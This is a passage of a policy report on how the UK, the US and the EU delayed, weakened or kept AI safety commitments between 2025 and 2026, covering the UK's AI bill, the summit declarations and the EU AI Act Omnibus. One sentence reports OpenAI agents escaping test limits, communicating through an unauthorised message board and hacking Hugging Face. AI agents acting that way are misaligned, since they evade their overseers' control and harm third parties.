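The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned to publish an AI bill before Christmas but had delayed it until at least the summer, because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers now wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover AI companies' use of copyrighted work.

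Combining AI safety and copyright made some sense, since Parliament's time is limited and musicians, writers and publishers were demanding action on copyright. But Labour had promised rules for only a handful of developers, and this fairly narrow safety bill now had to wait for a much harder dispute between the whole creative sector and the technology industry. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank close to Labour, had instead recommended a narrow bill on frontier safety that left technical details, such as thresholds and reporting formats, for officials to settle later.

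Ministers' answers then became vaguer. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". Under this approach, for example, a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals, and the company that built the underlying model has no special duties. This is reasonable for most AI, but the 2024 promise concerned the few models that are risky in many different uses, and Clark's statement did not address them.

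In January 2026 the government told the House of Lords that it would take a "long-term, science-led approach", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). In April Narayan repeated the argument for regulating at the point of use and described the institute's role as gathering evidence for government decisions. By then the government was not giving a date for the bill.

The question came up again in July 2026 after an accident in which several OpenAI agents got past the limits set for a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In September a government spokesperson conceded that ministers "should not assume" the existing rules would always be enough (Business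 Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). A week later Narayan (2026) told another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which left a law possible without committing the government to one. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) found that the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

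### Where the law stands in December 2026

In mid-October, ministers began to seek some powers another way, by proposing a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. The clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

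If Parliament passes the clause, officials could have a legal way to obtain models that companies now share by choice. But this would be weaker than requiring every developer to submit its models, because a minister who fears a dispute with the US government could choose not to use the power. The power would also be hard to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in Britain.

The House of Commons business committee decided to examine the bill containing the clause as part of an inquiry it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November. The MPs praised the institute but found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and they listed ten gaps. Keeping the 2024 promise could have filled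 some of these, such as the lack of any legal power to obtain a model. Others, including the lack of a power to halt a model's release, would take a much more ambitious law.

Twelve days later Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, gave MPs a bleak assessment of AI. He cited de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which the institute's two directors warned that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham's main proposal was an agreement among the G20 countries, whose summit Britain will host in November 2027, but he accepted that the world could not wait until then to act.

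On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a British AI law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). According to Constantin, he also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose access to the leading models if it tried.

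Reynolds's warning about access could mean that companies might stop selling their best models in Britain. They would lose a large market if they did. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in the country. The European Union already has a broad AI law, and American companies still do business there.

The other possible loss is the institute's early access to unreleased models. Constantin reported that officials fear a new regulator would put this access at risk. Their case is better here, because companies earn nothing directly by showing an unfinished model to British testers and may share less with an office that can punish them. The Tony Blair Institute had the same concern but still wanted a law, and it proposed keeping the testing institute separate from any regulator.

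The events of September weaken Reynolds's argument, because the institute lost early access to several models even though testing was voluntary and Britain had no law for companies to resent. Yet the same events show that the White House was willing to interfere with British testing, and it might do so more forcefully if Parliament imposed duties on American companies. The risk Reynolds described is real, but he has not shown that a law would make it much worse.

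### Why the institute lasted and the law did not arrive

The word "safety" in the institute's name had not restrained anyone, and the bias research that went with it was too small to have changed companies' behaviour much. The government needed only a speech, a press release and some letters to drop both. Afterwards the institute tested more models, gained a crime team and received more money. The renaming therefore took little effort, and the institute's later record shows that it did little damage. The announcement alone could not have shown this, because Kyle could have announced the same name on the same day and then cut the alignment research.

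The promised law is harder to judge because it has not been passed. The promise probably had little effect on companies while it stood. If they had been cooperating with the institute to avoid being compelled by law, their cooperation should have weakened as the bill receded, but the institute's access seems to have been at its best in May 2026, more than a year after the delays began. The later trouble reportedly came from a White House request. The law itself might have had a large effect if it had been passed.

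Ministers postponed the promised bill because openly abandoning it would have invited an argument. Each delay drew some criticism from committee chairs and experts, but led to no vote in Parliament and no court case. Keeping the promise would have meant drafting a difficult bill, settling or setting aside the copyright dispute, and risking a quarrel with both the American government and the companies Britain hoped to attract. As ministers waited, they came to depend more on those companies' models and had more to lose by legislating.

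The institute was easier to keep because it was useful to the people who decided whether to keep it. It gave ministers knowledge of unreleased models and some influence abroad, and it gave companies expert testing that they could ignore. The move towards "security" also gave it partners in defence and policing, who would have had reason to object if a later minister had tried to close it. The Treasury could fund the institute without a new law. By contrast, a law would mostly benefit people who never knew it had protected them from an accident.

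The institute's success also made the delay easier for ministers to defend. When asked about legal powers, they could describe its good work instead of admitting that they had no bill. But Labour had promised the institute a statutory basis as part of the same package, and that did not arrive either. A future minister could change its mission as easily as Kyle changed its name, because it remains a directorate within a government department.

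## The refusal of the US and the UK to sign the Paris summit declaration

On 11 February 2025, three days before Britain renamed its institute, the third AI summit ended in Paris with a declaration that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed. Their refusal to sign dominated the news, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. But very little of the declaration concerned safety, and the two governments objected to it for nearly opposite reasons.

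### What the signatories agreed to

France chaired the summit with India. The French presidency published the declaration as the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It has six paragraphs and applies only to civil uses of AI. The signatories set six priorities:

- making AI accessible to more people and countries
- keeping it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
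- helping innovation while avoiding market concentration
- guiding its effects on jobs
- making it sustainable
- coordinating its governance internationally

The declaration required little of its signatories. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya, launched a platform to share data, computing power and other resources for AI in the public interest. The full group of signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also reaffirmed that they would start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which the UN General Assembly had already adopted as goals. The declaration sets no deadlines and creates no duties for companies. All the EU's member states had approved it by 6 February. The Council of the EU's notice of their vote, *End of Written Procedure* (2025),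 labels it an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

The declaration's paragraph on safety has 69 words, roughly a tenth of the text. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits there and took note of the voluntary commitments made at them. They promised to keep working on transparency and addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". Elsewhere, "safe" appears twice in lists of adjectives, and "safety" once in a list of topics for global reflection, alongside gender equality and consumer protection. The declaration doesn't mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, models escaping human control or pre-deployment testing.

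The declaration added almost nothing to what governments were already doing on safety, so a government could have signed it without doing anything differently.

The French list of signatories has 57 countries, with Estonia entered twice, as well as international bodies and private organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy that adds Cambodia and lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China, India, Brazil, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed, as did every member of the G7 except the United States and Britain. Participants came from more than 100 countries, so dozens of other governments are also missing from the list, though some may never have been asked to sign.

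### Washington's objections

The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. The best clue is the speech that Vice-President JD Vance gave that morning, although he spoke for fifteen minutes without mentioning the declaration. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he called "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias and to protect American workers.

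Vance's best argument was that the companies asking most loudly for safety regulation are often the ones that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whether a proposed rule would help the public or the company. Large firms can absorb legal costs that small ones can't. He cited the EU's data protection law, which he said had led some small firms to block European users.

Vance's warning about regulation is fair, but the Paris declaration contained no regulations. Its priorities included avoiding market concentration, which he might have welcomed. He was mostly attacking European laws already in force.

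He objected to governments policing "so-called misinformation", and the declaration's promise to address risks to information integrity could be read as a commitment to do that. CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity, which seems the most likely reason they refused to sign. The administration had spent its first three weeks attacking diversity programmes and climate policy at home, and France was asking it to sign a text with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title.

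Vance qualified his position near the end of his speech, saying that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). But the administration had left the technical staff of its own AI Safety Institute out of the delegation, according to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). That decision is better evidence of its priorities than the missing signature, because other governments' testing experts would be in Paris and the American ones would have had work to do there.

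### London's objections

A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

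This describes the text accurately. The signatories named no security threat and left unclear how the various international forums on AI would fit together. But it is an odd reason to refuse, because a government that finds a harmless text too weak can sign it and say that it wanted more. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what exactly the government disagreed with.

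Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. *The Paris AI Summit*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with Washington. The timing made this plausible. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, including Britain's, and ministers were trying to stay on good terms with him. The Guardian reported the same month that ministers were delaying their AI bill for similar reasons. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

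Downing Street denied that Britain's refusal to sign was "about the US". A spokesman said the decision was about Britain's own national interest, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

Some evidence supports the denial. Britain said it wanted clearer rules on global governance, which would have made the declaration even less acceptable to Washington, so British officials were not simply repeating the American position. Their stress on security also matched the institute's new name three days later. In July 2025 a minister, Baroness Twycross, replied by letter to a question from the House of Lords about the refusal, giving the same two reasons in almost the same words (Twycross, 2025).

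In February 2026 Britain endorsed the declaration of the following summit, in New Delhi, although that text doesn't mention national security and is no clearer about global governance than the Paris one. By the standard Downing Street had set in Paris, Britain should have refused to sign it too. The United States also endorsed it, so the two governments made the same choice both times. Two matching decisions prove little on their own, but Britain's stated reason explains only the first. British officials probably did find the Paris text weak, but a wish to stay close to Washington better explains why they refused to sign it instead of signing and complaining.

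### How the wording on safety changed

Both countries had supported much more specific language at the first two summits:

| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and UK | Both joined | Both joined | Neither joined | Both joined |
| China | Joined | Did not join | Joined | Joined |
| Harms from AI models that the text names | "Catastrophic" harm, especially through cyberattacks and biotechnology | Help with chemical and biological weapons; evading human oversight | Risks to information integrity | None |
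| Next step on safety | An international research network | Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit | Continued work on transparency | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |

The Paris declaration contains none of the risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose and no explanation for their absence, though officials may have worked on them elsewhere. The governments that signed it let this goal lapse, as did the two that refused.

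The United States and Britain would not have preserved the earlier safety agenda by signing, because France had already removed most of it from the declaration. The Oxford academics welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and the future of work. Others, including the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, saw a loss. The centre's commentary, *The Paris Summit*, is subtitled "Au Revoir, global AI Safety?"

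Such texts may still have some effect. EPC notes that South Korea, France and Canada were among the governments that launched safety institutes after pledging to do so at Seoul. Some would probably have done so anyway. But others could check whether a government had built the institute it pledged, and the Paris declaration contained no comparable commitment on safety.

### Declining a new text and leaving an old one

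Declining to sign a new declaration leaves a government's earlier commitments in place. Neither the American nor the British government appears ever to have renounced the Bletchley or Seoul texts, so both still formally endorse them.

The United States came closer than the UK to renouncing its earlier commitments. According to *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025), a New York Times report, Vance went out of his way to distance himself from the Bletchley summit and from the speech his predecessor, Kamala Harris, gave at the time. But he did not say that the United States was withdrawing its support for the Bletchley declaration. The administration had revoked Biden's AI order by name, and it formally withdrew from several international organisations. It could easily have disowned the declaration too, but probably didn't bother because the declaration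 created no obligation that it needed to escape.

Britain had even less reason to renounce the Bletchley Declaration, which was named after its own summit. When reporters asked Downing Street about upsetting France, a spokesman said the government had always been clear about the need to build safety into AI "from the outset".

Both governments also kept some of the promises they had made at Bletchley. American and British officials attended the next summit, in New Delhi. The renamed American institute was still active in the international network in early 2026, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Britain released a new edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report discusses tests for dangerous capabilities and the thresholds that the summit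 texts no longer mentioned.

The refusals did not end the cooperation that began at Bletchley. That cooperation depended on institutes with staff and budgets, and the Paris declaration would not have funded or staffed them.

### What refusing cost

The refusals had little diplomatic effect. They were awkward for the French president, Emmanuel Macron, who had hosted the summit and had just defended the need for AI rules. The American refusal also had some symbolic weight because the declaration was the first international document drafted since Trump's return to office, according to the news site Worldcrunch. But no government appears to have retaliated against either country. Europe and the United States were quarrelling mainly about tariffs that week. India, which co-chaired the summit, welcomed both countries in New Delhi a year later.

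Business groups mostly approved. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called Vance's remarks "a much-needed paradigm shift". No company seems to have lost business because of the refusals, which is unsurprising since the declaration did not affect trade or market access.

British ministers faced criticism at home. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* reported strong objections from a range of critics. In a statement from the fact-checking charity Full Fact, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, warned that Britain risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader in safe and ethical AI. Credibility is difficult to measure, but Britain's standing among other governments' AI testers does not seem to have suffered much. Its institute became coordinator of the international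 network in December 2025.

In Parliament, the refusal led to a letter and, five months after the summit, a question in the Lords. The government did not have to win a vote.

There is little sign that refusing to sign earned Britain goodwill in Washington, if ministers hoped it would. The refusal may have avoided some irritation in 2025, but it did not secure favourable treatment on the subject ministers cared about most. By September 2026 the White House was reportedly delaying the British institute's access to new American models.

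### The return to signing in New Delhi

Brookings described the fourth summit, which India hosted in February 2026 and opened to 300,000 people, as closer to a trade show than a policy conference. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, spoke for the United States on 20 February and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) approved of the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but doubted that the new names were "much more than cosmetic". He complained that the UN dialogue on AI governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to start, maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that focusing on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy.

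The next day India published a declaration that the United States supported. It had 88 supporters at first, including China and the EU, and 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). All the G7 countries endorsed it, as did Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel.

Governments that disagree this much can still agree on a text if it requires very little of them. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". Its paragraph on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. It also recognises a voluntary "Trusted AI Commons", where anyone can find tools, benchmarks and advice. It does not name a dangerous capability or mention the Bletchley, Seoul or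 Paris summits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, observed that the security wording fits the Trump administration's positions. It is unclear whether American diplomats asked for it. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, already contained the security paragraph in its final form, so negotiators had settled it well before Kratsios spoke. India had its own reasons to prefer a text about access and growth. Brookings attributes the wider shift away from safety to many countries' wish to use AI and their fear of being excluded from it. That shift was already visible in the Paris text that the United States refused to sign, so the refusal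 does not easily explain it.

Brookings suggests that the American endorsement of India's text may show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That reading is reasonable, and the endorsement is a modest change from Paris, but the Paris declaration was non-binding too. The main difference is that India's text does not promise a UN dialogue and leaves out gender equality and information integrity. The United States seems to have objected to what the Paris text stood for, since neither text obliged it to do much.

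The return of the US and the UK to signing shows very little about their commitment to AI safety. The new declaration contained nothing on dangerous models, so signing it did not restore anything the two governments had dropped in Paris. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. An American or British signature there would be better evidence of a renewed commitment if the text again named specific dangers, as the Seoul ministers did, and set a date for addressing them.

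## Rollback of AI rules written into law

Weakening a statute takes a vote in a legislature, which the American and British reversals of early 2025 did not require. Statutes therefore help show whether commitments are harder to drop once they are written into law. In 2025 and 2026, the European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act, and Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect. California and New York kept their laws on frontier models, although President Trump and Republicans in Congress repeatedly tried to override state AI laws.

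### How the EU postponed part of its AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the largest of which was due on 2 August 2026. From then on, companies selling "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people's credit, would have had to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make sure a person could oversee the system.

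On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to postpone these duties in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both had to approve it before 2 August, or the duties would start on schedule.

The Parliament backed a delay on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council talked for about 12 hours on 28 April without reaching a deal. They disagreed over whether to exempt industries that already had their own safety rules, according to longform.social (2026), which cited Reuters. They settled the disagreement on 7 May. The Parliament approved the result on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

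The whole process took 250 days, which is quick for the EU, as the AI Act itself had taken more than three years to pass. Support fell from 89% of the votes cast in March to 65% in June, when 423 members voted for the final text, 57 voted against and 174 abstained. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported growing divisions, especially among French members, many of whom withheld their support.

Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's comparison, shows where the final text departs from the Commission's proposal. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on whether technical standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates, which will apply even if the standards are late. The Commission had also wanted to stop registering systems in sensitive fields that their makers had judged not to be high-risk. Legislators kept a simpler form of registration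 after the EU's data protection authorities objected. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, though this duty is weaker than before.

Machinery makers won the largest exemption. The AI Act no longer applies to their products directly, although the Commission must write similar requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

### What the Omnibus postponed, kept and added

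| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
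| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the rules were delayed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce them. Companies can't easily show that they meet unfinished standards, so some delay was reasonable. But the motive was also partly economic. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the bill through the Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and promised less red tape, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The other, Michael McNamara, stressed that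 the bill preserved the Act's structure.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Frequent software updates should limit this exemption, but companies now have sixteen more months to use it.

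The Omnibus did not change the duties or dates in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the revoked 2023 order. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

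On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The US and UK institutes have none of these powers.

The Omnibus even extended the AI Office's role. The Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect the company's premises in the EU. It probably lacks the resources to do all this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

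The ban on nudification apps was not in the Commission's proposal. It followed a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their consent. It applies to apps built to make such images and to general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

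Supporters of the delay gave up little by accepting this ban, since hardly any politician wanted to defend such apps. Still, reopening the Act gave its defenders a chance to add to it, a risk a president doesn't run when revoking an order.

### The liability proposal

The Commission dropped another AI measure much more easily because it had not yet become law. In September 2022 it had proposed a directive to help people sue over harm caused by AI. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have let them presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output, a link that outsiders would struggle to prove.

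On 11 February 2025, the day the Paris AI summit ended, the European Commission listed its proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal in its annual work programme, saying it foresaw no agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Some members of the European Parliament objected, but the Commission can withdraw its own proposals without a vote.

The directive might have restrained companies considerably, because a firm that expects to lose lawsuits has a reason to test its products. Its effect can't be known, since the Commission withdrew it before any court could apply it. Like Britain's promised AI bill, it had not yet become law, which made it much easier to abandon.

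### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In the United States, the nearest equivalents to the EU's rules for advanced models are state laws. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended act closely follows California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
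|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Serious safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the state within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
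| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

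Neither law limits how much risk a model may pose. A company chooses its own safety plan, and the state can penalise it for breaking that plan or lying about it. This lets a state attorney general enforce what was previously a voluntary promise.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In 2025 Congress came close to preempting state AI laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. In May the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Supporters tried to save the moratorium by cutting it to five years, but that compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

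This vote took place before either SB 53 or the RAISE Act was signed. It protected many state laws on varied subjects, including child safety and faked voices, which had supporters in both parties. Not all of the 99 senators were defending rules for frontier models, and some would probably have accepted a narrower text.

By November 2025 Republican lawmakers were trying again to stop states from enforcing AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add the measure to the yearly defence bill, but Congress left it out. Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December, which told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

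The federal government made two more moves in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to do this. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, had made the same point the previous December about the president, who can sue a state or withhold some money from it but can't repeal its laws.

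Colorado shows that such pressure can still work. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed, but Colorado had already postponed the original law once before Trump signed his order, and Polis had been uneasy about the law from the start.

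A draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover two of these subjects. The word "new" might spare laws already in force, though courts would probably have to decide.

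Trahan has since proposed the opposite approach, a federal minimum that would let states keep more protective rules. The proposal is more likely to get a hearing in the House after Democrats take control in January 2027. By late November 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules, SB 53 remained in force, and neither the task force nor the trade commission's theory had produced a court ruling.

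### How much the legal form explains

| Commitment | What it took to drop or weaken it | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 order | One president's signature | Fully revoked |
| EU liability proposal | A Commission decision, without a vote | Withdrawn |
| EU high-risk duties | 250 days, with votes in two EU institutions | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |
| Colorado's AI Act | A new state law, passed while lawsuits were pending | Replaced before it took effect |
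| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 18 months of federal attempts against state AI laws | Neither overridden |

Governments completely ended the two measures that were not statutes and suffered almost no political damage. Weakening the EU AI Act required a bill, a deadline and months of bargaining, and most of the Act survived. A commitment's legal form clearly affects how many people must agree to weaken or end it, and the need for their agreement limits how far a government can go.

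The difference between a statute and an executive order explains less about California and New York. Trump could revoke Biden's order because he had succeeded him as president, but he could not have revoked a California measure, whether it was a statute or a governor's executive order. SB 53 is protected from the federal government mainly because it is a state measure. Being a statute protects it from California's next governor, though no new governor has yet tested that protection.

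Rules also seem easier to weaken before they take effect. Both the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's law were weakened before companies had to comply with them. At that stage, companies can predict a rule's costs but nobody has experienced its benefits, so it has few defenders. The EU did not change its rules for general-purpose models, which had applied for almost a year. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it, which gave its opponents little time to ask for a delay. A competing explanation is that the weakened laws covered far more companies and therefore had more opponents. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations, and both may be right.

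### Whether durable laws start out weaker

If politicians and companies know that a law will be hard to repeal, they may work harder to weaken it before it passes. The resulting statute could last longer than an executive order but impose weaker limits.

California's record gives this argument some support. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has none of these requirements. New York's legislature also passed a stronger bill than the one that became law. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with fines of up to $30 million. Hochul had the ban removed and the maximum fine cut to $3 million.

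But SB 1047 would have been no harder to repeal than SB 53, so durability does not explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. He objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them. Industry opposed its immediate costs. The two governors' demands show that passing a law takes compromise, whether or not the law lasts.

Comparing the statutes with the 2023 order, which any president could end, is a better test of whether commitments that are easier to drop are more demanding. On the whole, the order required less of companies than SB 53 does. It made developers report to the government, including on planned training runs, which SB 53 does not require, but it did not make them follow a safety plan, as SB 53 does. The EU's Act is the most demanding of the three and the hardest to change, because 27 governments and a parliament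 share control of it.

The comparison is rough because these governments wanted different things. Executive orders would also be expected to be weak, because a president can impose duties on companies only with powers that Congress has already granted. The 2023 order, for example, used the Defense Production Act. An order avoids the bargaining over a bill, but it cannot create new powers as a bill can.

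Legislators can also soften a durable law by writing demanding duties and scheduling them years ahead. The EU did this in its 2024 AI Act and then postponed the date. Companies that had spent money preparing for August 2026 saw competitors gain by waiting, and some will now expect another delay. The new dates are fixed to discourage that expectation, but the original Act also set fixed dates.

### What the laws added and what followed

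The statutes added powers that the American and British commitments lacked. Before August 2026 no European authority could fine a company for failing to manage the risks of a frontier model, and before SB 53 no American state could penalise a developer for ignoring its own published safety plan. The laws added less than they might have, because many of the largest developers already published such plans. The high-risk duties would probably have changed more, because they apply to thousands of ordinary businesses that had made no promises about AI. Postponing these duties therefore removed more than the official language suggests, at least until the end of 2027, although it had little effect on the dangers that worried the Bletchley signatories.

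The main drawbacks of the postponement for the EU were the legislative time it took and the parts of the proposal that the Commission had to give up. No government lost office over it, and the majorities were comfortable. Governments can back out of a statute fairly easily when most of the people who must approve the change already want it.

By December 2026, the AI Office had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect. Federal pressure has not led to a retreat in California, at least, where Newsom's plans for mandatory safety standards came in November, eleven months after Trump's order against state AI laws.

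## What AI companies did after the commitments were dropped

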